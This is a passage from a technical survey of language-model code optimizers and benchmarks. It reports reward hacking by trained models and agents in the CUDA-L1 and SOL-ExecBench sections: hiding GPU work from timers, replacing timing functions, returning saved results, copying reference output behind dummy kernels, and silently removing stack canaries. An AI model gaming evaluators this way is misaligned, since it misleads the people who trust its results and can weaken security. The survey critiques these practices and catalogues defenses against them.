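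The researchers take this as evidence that SuperCoder's improvements generalize, and it does rule out the simplest worry about how they selected the programs. Oddly, though, Opus's gains nearly disappeared while SuperCoder's grew. SuperCoder may have learned optimizations that apply to almost any contest program, whereas Opus's gains may depend more on heavy computation, which random submissions have less of. Both sets come from CodeNet, so neither shows how SuperCoder would do on a library or a large application.

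### Without the compiler's assembly

When the prompt contained only the C program, SuperCoder produced nothing that compiled. The first version of the paper reports the same result for the untrained model, so training didn't cause the failure. In that version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest pass rate of the models tested without GCC's assembly, at 16.0%, compared with 58.5% when it was given the assembly.

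SuperCoder therefore edits compiler output and can't replace the compiler. That output supplies the directives, stack layout and library calls, which must all be correct before speed matters.

Models had less help in *QiMeng-NeuComBack* (2025), where they wrote assembly from a compiler's intermediate representation and then refined it. In one example, the model replaced two vector additions in the inner loop with one by calculating a constant in advance. Another example searched an array for the first element that meets an inequality. LLVM's `-O3` code checked one element at a time, while the model's code compared four floating-point numbers at once. The faster version may read up to three elements beyond the one it is looking for, which is safe only if the array extends that far.

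Assembly is also the compiler's final output, so the compiler can't build on an improvement made there. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, a C function uses a loop to count the bits set in a number. Opus replaced the loop with a single `popcnt` instruction, the same change that STOKE's tutorial demonstrates. Wei and colleagues describe this as beyond the reach of `gcc -O3`, but the comparison is a little unfair because GCC avoids `popcnt` by default. The earliest 64-bit x86 processors don't have the instruction, so a programmer has to enable it with another option.

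In *Agentic Code Optimization via Compiler-LLM Cooperation* (2026), a model made a similar change one stage earlier, in LLVM IR. It replaced the inner loop of a program with LLVM's built-in operation for counting bits. LLVM hadn't made that change by itself, but afterward it could vectorize the result, which the model hadn't attempted, and count the bits of eight numbers in each pass through the outer loop.

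### Newer models on the same benchmark

*InCoder-32B* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used SuperCoder's programs to test a 32-billion-parameter model for industrial programming, along with many general models. *InCoder-32B-Thinking* (2026) added a version that reasons before it answers. Neither comparison includes SuperCoder itself.

The published averages probably cover only the programs that passed. GLM-4.7 passed 20% of the time and averaged 8.6×, and if failures counted as 1×, its few passing programs would have to average 39×. The last column shows what the averages would be under Wei and colleagues' rule if this reading is right:

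| Model | Passed | Published average | Average with failures as 1× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.0% | 4.6× | 4.2× |
| InCoder-32B-Thinking | 93.0% | 3.93× | 3.7× |
| GLM-4.7 | 20.0% | 8.6× | 2.5× |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 64.0% | 2.0× | 1.6× |
| GLM-5 | 54.0% | 1.87× | 1.5× |
| InCoder-32B | 91.0% | 1.3× | 1.3× |

If the measurements are comparable, the average speedup from general models rose in about a year from 1.43× for Claude Opus 4 to around 4× for Claude Sonnet 4.6, without special training on this task. The improvement in pass rate is more convincing, because a few programs can easily distort an average speedup over a small sample. Every pass rate in the comparison is a whole number of percent, which suggests that Yang and colleagues tested about 100 programs. If one program ran 361 times as fast and the other 99 gained nothing, the average would be 4.6×. A median would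 show whether a few large speedups raised the average.

InCoder-32B had a 91.0% pass rate, but correctness means little by itself on this benchmark because a copy of the input assembly passes every test. Yang and colleagues found that 83% of the model's failures were such copies, so they must have counted copying as a failure to optimize. If the other 17% of failures were the 9% of programs that didn't pass, the model returned about 44% of all programs unchanged.

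The reasoning version had almost the same pass rate as its predecessor but tripled the speedup. *InCoder-32B-Thinking* says it surpasses Claude Sonnet 4.6 on this benchmark, which is true of the pass rate but not of the speedup.

Its training also used an unusual correctness check, in which a second model predicted what the compiler and tests would report. The researchers built training examples from repeated attempts to fix a program, including the errors after each attempt. Running every attempt would have been slow, so they used predictions for many of them. For code optimization, the predictions matched the real result in 96% to 97% of individual attempts. The researchers ran some programs to find wrong predictions and retrained the second model on them. But between these checks, a wrong program could enter the training data as a correct one without ever having run.

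## What the assembly tests could not see

SuperCoder's tests compare what the old and new programs print on about nine inputs. An edit can pass them and still remove a security check or use an instruction that some processors lack. Wei and colleagues catalogued the edits behind many of the faster programs on their benchmark, and some of those edits remove such a check or use such an instruction.

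The catalogue covers Claude Opus 4, keeping the best of eight samples for each program. It doesn't cover SuperCoder, the model that Wei and colleagues trained. They sorted the edits into nine types and counted only programs that passed every test. The exact percentages they give fit a total of 151 programs, so "a quarter" means roughly 38. These were the most common types:

| Type of edit | Share of programs | Example |
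|---|---|---|
| Loop restructuring | 68.2% | Unrolling or reordering a loop |
| Arithmetic | 45.0% | Using a shift in place of a multiplication |
| Address calculation | 30.5% | Simplifying the offset into an array |
| Stack canary removal | About a quarter | Deleting a check at the end of a function |
| Algorithmic simplification | About a quarter | Calling a library function in place of custom code |

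The other four types are different use of registers, simpler function calls, specialized instructions and fewer conditional branches. The shares add up to more than 100% because one program can contain several types of edit.

### Stack canaries

A function keeps its local variables in an area of memory called the stack, near the address where the program should continue when the function ends. If the function writes past the end of a local array (a buffer overflow), it can overwrite that address. An attacker who controls the input can sometimes use this to take over the program.

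A stack canary is a guard value that detects such overflows. Kees Cook (2014), in *-fstack-protector-strong*, explains that the compiler adds code to put a known value on the stack when a function starts and to check it when the function returns. If the value has changed, the program aborts. In the GCC output that Wei and colleagues print, the final check takes three instructions:

```
movq  8(%rsp), %rax    # load the canary from the stack
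subq  %fs:40, %rax     # compare it with the original value
jne   .L14             # jump to the failure code if they differ
```

Opus's version of the program returns without this check.

Suppose a program reads a name into an array with room for eight characters. A 20-letter name should make the program abort if it has the canary, but without the canary the program may crash, print nonsense or keep running with corrupted memory. If every name in the tests fits in the array, both versions print the same output. Contest inputs normally stay within the problem's stated limits, so adding more of them wouldn't reveal the difference.

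Tests can detect a canary that a model has only partly removed. GPT-4o often left out the code that sets up the canary, and many of its programs crashed. If the final check was still there, the program would compare the original value with whatever was on the stack and abort, even on ordinary input.

Wei and colleagues say they want a program that matches GCC's assembly on every possible input. If a program's arrays can overflow, removing the canary breaks that match. The edit is still legal relative to the C source, because C leaves a buffer overflow undefined. A prover that compared the new program with the source under the refinement standard could therefore accept it.

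### Checked library calls

The same GCC output calls `__printf_chk` where the C program presumably calls `printf`. This substitution comes from Fortify Source, a feature that replaces common library functions with versions that make extra checks, such as whether data fits in its destination buffer. `__printf_chk` checks for misuse of `%n`, a format code that makes `printf` write to memory. It aborts the program if `%n` appears in a format string stored in writable memory, since an attacker might have put it there.

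Opus changed the call back to plain `printf`. An output test would detect the difference only if its input were this kind of attack.

Neither removal does harm in the printed example. The format string is a constant, so the `%n` check could never fail. The local storage below the canary is only eight bytes, apparently for the two integers the program reads, so there is probably no array to overflow. But the tests would also pass if Opus removed the canary from a program that reads text into a fixed array, where the canary is useful.

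Some of the changed calls had no security check to begin with. Wei and colleagues' example of this type of edit replaces `__isoc99_scanf` with `scanf`. The two functions differ in how they interpret a rarely used format code, so the replacement shouldn't affect security or noticeably change the speed.

### Whether the removals saved time

Wei and colleagues do not isolate how much of the speedup came from each type of edit, and they call doing so automatically for assembly an open problem. The canary and `printf` edits probably contributed little. A canary adds about six instructions, or a nanosecond or two, to each call of a protected function. Starting a program takes roughly a millisecond, so removing the canary from `main`, which runs once, would have no measurable effect. Removing one from a small function that the program calls millions of times could matter. The checked and plain versions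 of `printf` share nearly all their code, so replacing one with the other should save little too.

The printed example also gives little reason to expect a speedup. The program looks for the largest number, up to some limit, that divides another number evenly, and it tries each candidate in turn. GCC's loop executes 7 instructions per unsuccessful candidate, and Opus's executes 10. Each loop contains one division, which takes much longer than the other instructions, so the loops probably run at about the same speed. Opus's version avoids one jump, the canary check and the checked call, but GCC's version executes each of these at most once per run. Wei and colleagues present the example as an optimization that the compiler can't make, but don't report a speedup for it.

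A fairer baseline would be easy to make by compiling with `-fno-stack-protector`, which turns canaries off, and undefining `_FORTIFY_SOURCE`, which restores the plain calls. If the baseline programs then ran 3% faster, an average speedup of 1.43× would fall to about 1.39×. If their speed didn't change, the removals would have contributed nothing to the speedup. Wei and colleagues don't report this comparison, but the instruction counts suggest that most of the gain would remain.

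The comparison also matters because `gcc -O3` produces different code on different systems. According to Microchip's *Stack-protector Options*, stack protection is off unless the programmer enables it. Ubuntu's *CompilerFlags* lists `-fstack-protector-strong` as a default, and Ubuntu's *Default compiler and linker flags* lists Fortify Source as another. Wei and colleagues' baseline has both protections, so they probably used Ubuntu or a system with similar defaults.

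The "strong" setting protects any function that takes the address of a local variable. A contest program does this whenever it reads a number into a local variable with `scanf("%d", &n)`. Many of the 200 baseline programs therefore probably have a canary even though they have no array that could overflow.

These defaults have distorted benchmark results before. Shao (2018), in *An question about default opened option "-fstack-protector-strong"*, describes measuring the overhead of stack protection in Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript. The results looked strange because Ubuntu's compiler had already turned the protection on in the version that was supposed to lack it.

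Losing these protections matters for software that handles input from strangers, though hardly for a contest program. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Compiler Options Hardening Guide for C and C++* recommends both for all C and C++ code. A developer who wants to do without them can turn them off with a compiler option, which is safer than having a language model remove them unannounced.

Wei and colleagues don't report whether SuperCoder makes the same edits. Its reward doesn't penalize them, but it would do little to reinforce them if they save almost no time.

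### The popcnt example

Wei and colleagues' other printed example is the bit-counting loop that Opus replaced with `popcnt`, an instruction that GCC doesn't use by default. For a generic 64-bit x86 processor, GCC's *x86 Options* lists only the basic 64-bit instructions and the extensions MMX, SSE, SSE2 and FXSR. It lists POPCNT for Intel's Nehalem processors and Intel's later mainstream ones. A programmer can allow the instruction with `-mpopcnt`, `-march=nehalem`, or `-march=native`, which permits everything the compiling machine supports. Wei and colleagues don't report using any such option.

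GCC can make this replacement itself for at least one kind of loop. Godbolt (2025), in *Pop goes the...population count?*, compiled a function that counts bits by clearing the lowest one each time. GCC kept the loop by default, but with `-march=westmere`, which targets a processor from 2010, it produced a single `popcnt`. Wei and colleagues' loop is different:

```c
/* Godbolt's method */
while (x) { x &= x - 1; res++; }

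/* Wei and colleagues' loop */
while (x > 0) { res += x & 1; x >>= 1; }
```

Godbolt warns that compilers recognize some similar loops but not all, so GCC might keep the second loop even when it is allowed to use `popcnt`. In that case, Opus would have found an optimization that the compiler missed. Compiling the example again with `-mpopcnt` would show whether GCC keeps the loop.

The example is also less independent than it looks. GCC's output in the paper matches the listing in the *STOKE* tutorial instruction for instruction, apart from padding. The tutorial has been public for years, so Opus may have seen both the problem and its solution during training. When the first version of the paper appeared, Levine (2025) called the example "contrived" in *Paper*, a post to the newsgroup comp.compilers, and said the whole approach seemed like "asking for trouble".

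A test on one computer can't establish that a program will run on another. This hardly matters for `popcnt`, which only very old processors lack, but it matters more for newer instructions. GCC lists the AVX-512 vector instructions as supported on Intel's Ice Lake processors but not on the later Alder Lake ones. A rewrite that used AVX-512 could pass every test on an Ice Lake machine and crash on an Alder Lake one. Programs compiled with `-march=native` carry the same risk, but in that case the programmer has chosen to take it.

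### What the coverage figures measure

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a formal equivalence checker would be better than tests, but say that existing checkers for assembly can't handle the loops and branches in their programs. They argue that the tests' high coverage (96.2% of lines and 87.3% of branches) substantially reduces the risk of undetected errors.

High coverage helps because tests can't catch an error in a line they never execute. But coverage doesn't measure how many different values the tests try on each line. A single test of a program that computes the sum from 1 to n can cover every line and still miss the overflow.

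The tests miss about one branch in eight, and a model could save time in those branches without failing a test. If an untested branch handles a rare case, deleting it may make the program slightly faster, and the reward would then favor the deletion.

Tests that cover all of the original program may also miss parts of the rewrite. Suppose a loop adds up an array one element at a time, and a model rewrites it to add four at a time, with separate code for any elements left over. If every test array has a length divisible by four, the leftover code never runs, even though the tests cover all of the original loop. Source-code coverage wouldn't include the canary check either, because that check doesn't exist in the C program.

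The concession about checkers is mostly fair, although Wei and colleagues cite only STOKE's original prover, and later work on STOKE did prove some loops equivalent. According to the *STOKE* README, the full proof method for loops "isn't very robust" and the tool may not support the instructions that newer compilers produce. Whole programs of about 130 lines that also read input and print results would be much harder to check than the short functions STOKE was built for. Wei writes in the thesis abstract that assembly written by language models "lacks correctness guarantees".

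### Wrong rewrites that passed their tests

Differential fuzzing tests more inputs than a small test suite and takes less effort than a proof. It generates many inputs automatically, runs the old and new programs on each one, and compares the results.

In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) used this method to measure how many wrong rewrites ordinary tests miss. They asked six language models to make Python programs from three standard benchmarks either faster or simpler, and to return the original if they couldn't change it safely. After removing rewrites that timed out or didn't compile, they had 3,538 left.

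Each rewritten function ran on 2,000 generated inputs and each complete program on 1,000. The inputs followed rules about what the program should accept, which GPT-4 inferred and people checked. A rewrite counted as wrong if any output differed from the original's. Between 19% and 35% of each model's rewrites failed, with GPT-4o doing best. Requests for speed and for simplicity produced errors at about the same rate.

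Dristi and Dwyer then ran the wrong rewrites on the benchmarks' own tests. The last column estimates how many of the rewrites that passed were wrong, assuming that all the equivalent ones passed:

| Benchmark | Tests per problem | Wrong rewrites | Wrong rewrites that passed | Share of passing rewrites that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 333 of 1,507 | 69 (20.7%) | 5.6% |
| MBPP | 3.0 | 194 of 766 | 42 (21.6%) | 6.8% |
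| APPS | 21.2 | 406 of 1,265 | 91 (22.4%) | 9.6% |

The number of tests is a poor guide to how many errors they catch. APPS has seven times as many tests per problem as MBPP, but its tests missed a slightly larger share of the errors. Its programs are longer and more complicated, and Dristi and Dwyer suspect that many of its tests exercise the same code paths.

SuperCoder's benchmark has about nine tests per program, so it might miss errors at a similar rate. For Opus, 77 of the 200 programs compiled but failed the tests. If the tests caught 78% of the wrong programs that compiled, about 21 of the 103 that passed would also be wrong. This estimate is probably too high, because assembly mistakes often crash the program immediately, which makes them easier to catch than Python mistakes.

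The same calculation is not reliable for SuperCoder. It gives less than one undetected error, since only two of SuperCoder's programs compiled and then failed the tests. But training penalized SuperCoder for errors that the tests caught and rewarded it for fast programs with errors that they missed, so the number of caught errors is no longer a good guide to the number of missed ones. Fuzzing SuperCoder's programs would give a much better estimate and would need only the original programs and valid inputs.

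A rewrite without a stack canary would usually pass fuzzing too, because the generated inputs follow the program's rules and would not normally overflow an array.

### Counting slowdowns as 1×

The tests also provide the running times. As with PIE, counting slowdowns as 1× can turn errors in those times into apparent gains. Suppose a model returns a program unchanged, and timing noise makes it measure either 0.8× or 1.25×, with equal chances. The plain average is 1.025×. Under the scoring rule, the 0.8× becomes 1×, and the average is

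$$\frac{1 + 1.25}{2} = 1.125.$$

Keeping the fastest of eight such samples raises the average to almost 1.25×. SuperCoder's training reward doesn't have this rule, so the extra bias affects only the published scores.

The untrained Qwen model's results are good evidence that ordinary noise was much smaller than this. The model passed the tests for about 123 of the 200 programs, but its 75th percentile speedup was 1.00×, so no more than about 50 programs measured noticeably faster than the baseline. If noise had been as large as in the example, about half of the 123 would have measured 1.25× even if the model had improved none of them, and the 75th percentile would have been 1.25×.

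This also gives a rough limit on the noise. Suppose none of the 123 programs was really faster and the errors followed a bell curve. Since only 50 measured above 1.005×, the standard deviation of the errors would be at most about 2%. Noise of that size would add less than 1% to a single-sample average and about 3% to a best-of-eight average.

But the percentile can't rule out a few very large timing errors. The untrained model's average speedup was 1.10×, and at most 50 programs measured faster, so those programs must have averaged at least 1.4×. Some of these speedups may be real, but when Shypula and colleagues timed identical programs with the same tool, the top 5% of pairs showed a speedup of 1.91×. If 5% of the 123 passing programs had errors that large, the errors would account for about 0.03 of the 0.10 gain.

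Rare errors can't explain SuperCoder's results, because three-quarters of its programs measured at least 1.17× as fast as the baseline.

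## 2025 to 2026: Optimizers that changed the measurement

Random timing errors had little effect on SuperCoder's results. But a program can also cause timing errors, and a speed reward then favors the programs that cause the largest errors in their favor.

An evaluator records how long a program took and whether its output was right. Most of the shortcuts described so far, such as removing a stack canary, exploit a weak check. Both records are true for the tested inputs, but the tests don't expose what is wrong with the program. Misleading the evaluator means making one of the records false, for example by doing the work while the timer isn't running or by returning an answer saved from an earlier run.

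GPU code offers an optimizer more chances to change the measurement than SuperCoder's programs did. Wei and colleagues timed each SuperCoder program from outside, as a separate process. GPU benchmarks often load the generated code into the same Python process as the timer and the checker, and that process keeps running while the GPU works in the background.

### Work outside the timer

The best-documented case from training is *CUDA-L1* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which trained DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, to speed up the 250 tasks in KernelBench. Each task comes with a reference program in PyTorch, a Python library for machine learning. The model first learned from 2,105 working programs by six models, including DeepSeek-V3, then from correct programs it wrote during training. The last stage used GRPO with a reward equal to the speedup, and each prompt included earlier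 programs with their scores for the model to compare.

A GPU takes its work from queues called streams. KernelBench placed a start marker and an end marker in the main stream and measured the time between them. Some generated programs put their calculation in a second stream, so the GPU could reach the end marker almost immediately, while the calculation was still running. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) points out that a later correctness check can still pass, because the calculation has finished by then.

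DeepReinforce's *CUDA-L1* (2025) reports that 82 of the 250 generated programs (32.8%) used this loophole, which produced an overall speedup of 18×. An earlier version of the paper gave an average of 17.7× as its main result, so that figure probably included the false speedups too.

Li and colleagues had taken unusual care to reduce timing noise. They gave each program a GPU to itself, ran it and the reference in random order for 30 minutes, discarded measurements that varied too much, and remeasured any speedup above 3× on a second GPU. These precautions reduce random errors, but if the timer misses some of a program's work, it does so on every run and every GPU, and repeating the measurement gives the same wrong number. Checking the output on 1,000 random inputs, where earlier work had used five, didn't help either.

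The earlier results contained a warning sign. The average speedup was 12.3× on single operations but 50.8× on complete AI models. Li and colleagues took this as evidence that their system was especially good at complex programs, but work hidden from the timer could produce the same pattern. If starting the work takes 0.1 milliseconds and the timer measures only that, a 5-millisecond calculation appears to run 50× faster and a 50-millisecond one 500× faster.

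The average speedup measured with the faulty timer rose from 4.12× before training with the speed reward to 17.7× after it. The increase is consistent with the reward making the loophole more common, but it also includes real improvements.

### The repairs and the scores afterward

DeepReinforce lists two other ways the programs gained false speedups. Some did less work by reducing sizes set by the task, such as the number of items to process at once. Others saved their results and returned them when a later input had the same memory address, even if the data there had changed.

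The developers changed the timer to wait for every stream, because telling the model not to use the loophole wasn't enough. For the other two tricks, they added instructions to the prompt forbidding them and had a second model, DeepSeek-R1, check the generated code. DeepSeek-R1 detected over 60% of the exploits. If a third of programs contained an exploit and the checker missed 40% of those, about 13% of programs would still earn a false reward, and training would favor the kinds of exploit it missed. A database of more than 500 known exploits improved detection.

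They also limited the reward to 1.5 standard deviations from its running average. Like ACECode's cap, this reduces the reward for a false speedup but doesn't remove it.

These are the results on an A100 GPU:

| Speedup over the PyTorch reference | Earlier version | After the repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 17.7× | 3.12× |
| 75th percentile | 7.08× | 2.25× |
| Median | 1.81× | 1.42× |
| Largest | 449× | 120× |

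The average speedup fell by 82% and the median by only 22%, since most of the programs had not used the loophole. After the repairs, the programs for 226 of the 250 tasks still ran more than 1.01× as fast as the reference. The average speedup over `torch.compile`, PyTorch's own optimizer, was 2.77×. The model's training examples came from the same 250 tasks, so these scores don't show how well the model would do on new tasks.

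The remaining 120× speedup comes from a badly designed task, not from the timer. The task runs a 3D convolution, replaces every positive number with zero, and then replaces every negative number with zero. The result is always zero, so the generated program skips the calculation and returns stored zeros. The program is correct, but its speedup is little evidence of an ability to optimize convolutions. Without that task, the average speedup would be about 2.65×. Another large speedup, of 64×, comes from a real algorithmic improvement. The program multiplies each row of a matrix by a number instead of first building a second matrix that is almost entirely zeros.

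Outside testers questioned the baseline as well as the timer. On the Hugging Face page for *CUDA-L1*, one tester complained that some programs got their speedup by turning on PyTorch features that the reference could have used too. After correcting the timing and removing those features, the tester found speedups below 1.5× on five randomly chosen tasks. Five is a small sample, and the result isn't surprising given a median of 1.42×. The developers replied that they had fixed the synchronization and added stronger baselines. Against one of these, which used CUDA graphs to replay GPU operations with little overhead, the median speedup fell to 1.20×, and only 147 of 229 tasks were faster.

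### Programs that only looked like new GPU code

Many GPU projects also require the model to write its own kernel, which gives the evaluator a third thing to record that the optimizer can falsify. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes six kinds of program that falsified this record during reinforcement learning. Some called the standard PyTorch operation and then passed its result through a kernel that only copied it. Others ran a kernel and ignored its output, or defined one and never ran it.

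*Dr. Kernel* (2026) puts the speedup from copying the reference at about 1.0×, but copying is still an easy way to earn reward for a model that can't yet write a working kernel. Small models often copied the reference in *Kevin* (2025), which attributes this to the way training normalizes rewards. If seven of eight programs for a prompt fail and score 0, and the eighth is a copy, GRPO's formula gives the copy an advantage of about 2.6 however small its reward, so the update strongly favors copying.

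A stronger starting model reduced the problem in that project but didn't end it. The model wrote kernels for trivial steps and left the computationally heavy ones to PyTorch, until the researchers gave a score of 0 to any program that used PyTorch's ready-made operations.

### Agents that were asked to optimize

In the 2026 projects, researchers gave existing models a task and tools and asked for faster code, without training them on the benchmark's score. The 2026 rates show how often agents produced exploits when asked for speed. They can't be compared directly with CUDA-L1's 32.8%, which came after training had rewarded the exploit.

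At NVIDIA, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, ran optimizing agents on 235 GPU tasks taken from 124 AI models. Their checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total:

| Reason for rejection | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Calculating with lower numerical precision | 259 |
| Replacing the functions that measure time | 134 |
| Putting work in a stream the timer doesn't cover | 100 |
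| Returning saved results | 67 |
| Other | 29 |

The most common reason, reduced numerical precision, belongs with the weak checks. A program that calculates with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones really is faster, and its output passes if the allowed error is too large. This can be a good optimization, and Lin and colleagues accept it when the result stays within tight limits. Apart from the reduced-precision cases, about 8% of submissions misled the evaluator, counting only the exploits that the checks caught.

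One of their cases may have been an accident. The program used a feature that records a series of GPU operations and replays them, but a mismatch between two libraries left the main calculation out of the recording. The first run produced the right output and passed the check, but the timed replays did nothing. A bug like this earns the same reward as a deliberate trick, so a check has to catch both.

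In *PERFOPT-Bench*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested seven combinations of a model and an agent framework on 12 ordinary C programs. After the first round, they inspected the implausibly large speedups and identified seven shortcuts. They recorded three raw speedups for these, 107.9×, 110× and 492.8×. They then added explicit rules to the task descriptions and reran the affected tasks. Six gave valid speedups, from 1.0× to 13.1×, and they discarded the seventh.

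In a typical case, the agent studied how the benchmark used the program and rewrote the program to suit that pattern, without changing the tests. For example, if a benchmark always stores values that can be computed from their keys, a program can answer every lookup correctly without keeping a dictionary. One of the new rules forbids this by requiring a dictionary lookup to return the value that the program stored.

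The check is weak here too, because the program really is that fast on the benchmark. In at least one of the seven cases, though, the model misled the evaluator by substituting a different file for the one the build should have produced. Cui and colleagues also note that fitting a program to a known workload can be sound engineering if its users will run only that workload. Their test is whether the speedup remains on different but equivalent data. Six of the seven cases involved GPT-5.5, but only one expert reviewed the results, and only the suspicious ones, so this isn't a reliable comparison between models.

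### Which defenses catch which shortcuts

More tests do nothing about a false time, and a better timer does nothing about a wrong program. The main defenses cover different shortcuts:

| Defense | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed timer that waits for all work | Hidden work, altered timing functions | Anything that really is faster |
| Fresh inputs, checked on timed runs | Saved results | Errors on kinds of input that never appear |
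| Hidden workloads | Programs fitted to the visible benchmark | Flaws that both workloads share |
| Review of the code | Either kind, if the reviewer notices | Subtle or disguised changes |

A sealed timer is one that the program can't tamper with or evade by doing work that goes untimed. *AutoTuneBench* (2026) lets the agent edit only one file and keeps the timer and the reference out of its reach. SOL-ExecBench checks that the program hasn't altered the timing functions and forbids extra streams, which also rules out some legitimate programs that use several streams to run faster. RealisticTritonBench runs each kernel inside the complete AI framework, where later steps presumably have to wait for the kernel's output.

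To catch programs that return saved results, the harness has to change the input between timed runs and check the output of every run. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) rotates through several inputs, so an answer saved from the previous run fails. SOL-ExecBench also moves the data to a new memory address each time. The harness has to protect the reference's output too. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) warns that a program can request memory, write nothing to it, and pass because the memory still holds the correct answer from the reference's run.

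HPCAgent-Bench hides its final inputs from agents by generating them with a secret seed. The scores that agents see while working use a different seed.

Of these defenses, only code review can catch both kinds of shortcut. SOL-ExecBench has a language model read every submission before running it, but some submissions contained encoded machine code, so the reviewer could not read the actual program. A person also reviews any program that might become a new baseline.

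Implausibly fast programs are worth inspecting. Lin and colleagues estimate the shortest time the GPU could take for each task, based on the amount of arithmetic and data involved, and inspect any program that appears to beat it. This misses modest exploits. If a program that does all its work takes five times the minimum, hiding work could make it look nearly five times as fast without triggering an inspection. The estimate also ignores the values in the data, so the program that returned zeros could beat it legitimately.

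AutoTuneBench sends every speedup above 10× for human review. On KernelBench, this rule stopped two programs with reported speedups of 61,000×. Their tasks were variants of ReLU, an operation that leaves positive numbers unchanged. Every test input was positive, so the programs passed by returning their input unchanged. The timings were accurate, but a single negative test input would have shown that the programs were incorrect.

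## 2025 to 2026: Equivalence proofs in place of tests

The two ReLU programs in AutoTuneBench passed their tests because none of the test inputs was negative. A prover itself searches for inputs on which two programs differ. STOKE had a prover in 2012, but it handled only short, loop-free assembly. Wei and colleagues relied on tests because they knew of no checker that could handle their programs. Alive2, a more capable prover for LLVM IR, has been available since 2021, and several groups have since connected language models to it.

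### How Alive2 compares two functions

Alive2 checks refinement with a solver called Z3. Leaving out some details of LLVM's undefined values, Z3 looks for a counterexample, an input x such that

$$\text{old}(x)\ \text{is defined} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{new}(x)\neq\text{old}(x),$$

where an undefined result from the new function counts as different. Alive2 compares the contents of memory in a similar way.

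Lopes and Regehr illustrate this with division. One function returns x/y, and a second returns 8888 if y is 0 and x/y otherwise. An optimizer may replace the first with the second, because division by zero is undefined, so the replacement can do anything when y is 0. Alive2 rejects the reverse replacement and gives the counterexample y = 0, where the original returns 8888 and the replacement divides by zero.

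A less obvious error comes from LLVM itself. Lopes and colleagues used Alive2 to find a bug in how LLVM vectorized the sum of four 8-bit numbers:

```
old:  ((a + b) + c) + d
new:  (a + c) + (b + d)
```

LLVM had marked every addition in both versions as never overflowing. If one overflows anyway, LLVM treats the result as poison, a kind of undefined value that spreads to everything calculated from it. Suppose a and c are 100, and b and d are −100. The old version's running total goes from 0 to 100 and back to 0. The new version starts with 100 + 100 = 200, which is more than an 8-bit signed number can hold, so its result is poison.

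A test would probably miss this because, on an ordinary processor, the two overflows cancel out and the new version still returns 0. But a later optimization could rely on the false mark. Removing the mark from the new version fixed the problem.

### Loops and unfinished proofs

Alive2 needs a high limit on loop iterations to check vectorized loops. If one vectorized iteration does the work of 32 original ones, Alive2 has to check 64 iterations of the original loop to cover two of the vectorized loop. Each extra iteration makes the solver's problem harder, so fewer proofs finish.

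Lopes and colleagues also tried Alive2 on 36 LLVM bugs that others had reported, and it detected 29. One of the seven it missed appeared only after about 65,000 iterations, and another involved an infinite loop. It missed the other five because of a simplifying assumption about which variables a function call can change. If Alive2 accepts an optimization, that is therefore strong evidence that the optimization is correct, but not a guarantee for every possible run.

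More often, Alive2 reaches no verdict. Lopes and colleagues ran it while compiling five C programs, including the database SQLite, with a limit of one minute per solver call. These are the combined results for about 24,000 function pairs that LLVM's passes had changed:

| Outcome | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5,364 | 22% |
| Incorrect | 84 | 0.3% |
| Out of time or memory | 5,934 | 24% |
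| Unsupported feature | 12,840 | 53% |

Raising the time limit to five minutes increased the number of correct verdicts by less than 5%. Alive2 has probably improved since 2021, when it did not support function pointers or many library functions. A compiler developer can find bugs with a tool that settles a quarter of cases, because each counterexample is useful by itself, but a training run needs a score for every program the model writes.

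### Proofs after generation

LLM-Vectorizer, from 2025, used a language model to rewrite loops to process several array elements at once, with Alive2 as a final filter. *LLM-VeriOpt* (Fang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alive2 verified 38% of these rewrites and showed that many programs that had passed their tests were wrong. Some of the remaining 62% may be correct loops that Alive2 couldn't verify.

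With this kind of filter, a user doesn't have to trust the model. The system keeps the original code whenever a proof fails or times out, so a bad rewrite leads only to a missed speedup. At a 38% acceptance rate, though, most loops stay unchanged.

### A prover inside the reward

Fang and colleagues tried to raise the acceptance rate by adding Alive2 to the training reward. They trained Qwen2.5 3B to do the job of `instcombine`, the LLVM pass that merges and simplifies short groups of instructions. The model takes a whole function in unoptimized IR and rewrites it. The training set had 34,190 functions from the LLVM and GCC test suites, and the test set had 4,386.

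The first reward combines a proof with imitation of LLVM:

$$r = t\,\big(1 + a(1 + m)\big) + b$$

Here t is 1 if the answer has the right format, a is 1 if Alive2 proves it correct, and m is 1 if it is identical to `instcombine`'s output. Each is otherwise 0. b is the answer's BLEU text similarity to that output, from 0 to 1. A correctly formatted answer scores at least 2 with a proof and less than 2 without one. The similarity term lets the model learn from failed attempts, which would otherwise all score the same.

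An unchanged copy of the input is easy to prove correct, so it also scores at least 2. Copying therefore scores higher than any failed attempt at optimization, although a proven match with `instcombine` scores 4.

Training directly on this reward often collapsed because so few attempts passed. Fang and colleagues instead used the first run to collect wrong answers and Alive2's error messages. They fine-tuned the model on examples with a wrong answer, its error message and a correct version, along with answers that were right the first time. They then returned to GRPO and also rewarded the model for predicting Alive2's verdict on its first attempt.

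The last stage dropped `instcombine`'s answers and rewarded speed:

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if there is no proof or } u \le 1 \\ \min\!\left(1,\ \dfrac{u-1}{U-1}\right)^{\gamma} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where u is the estimated speedup and U is a cap, set so that `instcombine` reaches it on about a fifth of the training functions. The exponent γ is greater than 1, which gives large speedups disproportionately more reward. Copies now score 0.

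| Outcome on 4,386 functions | Untrained model | After correctness training | After speed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven correct and changed | 16.4% | 88.2% | 88.3% |
| Proven correct, but a copy | 56.8% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Different behavior | 4.2% | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| Invalid IR | 21.1% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Inconclusive | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.5% |

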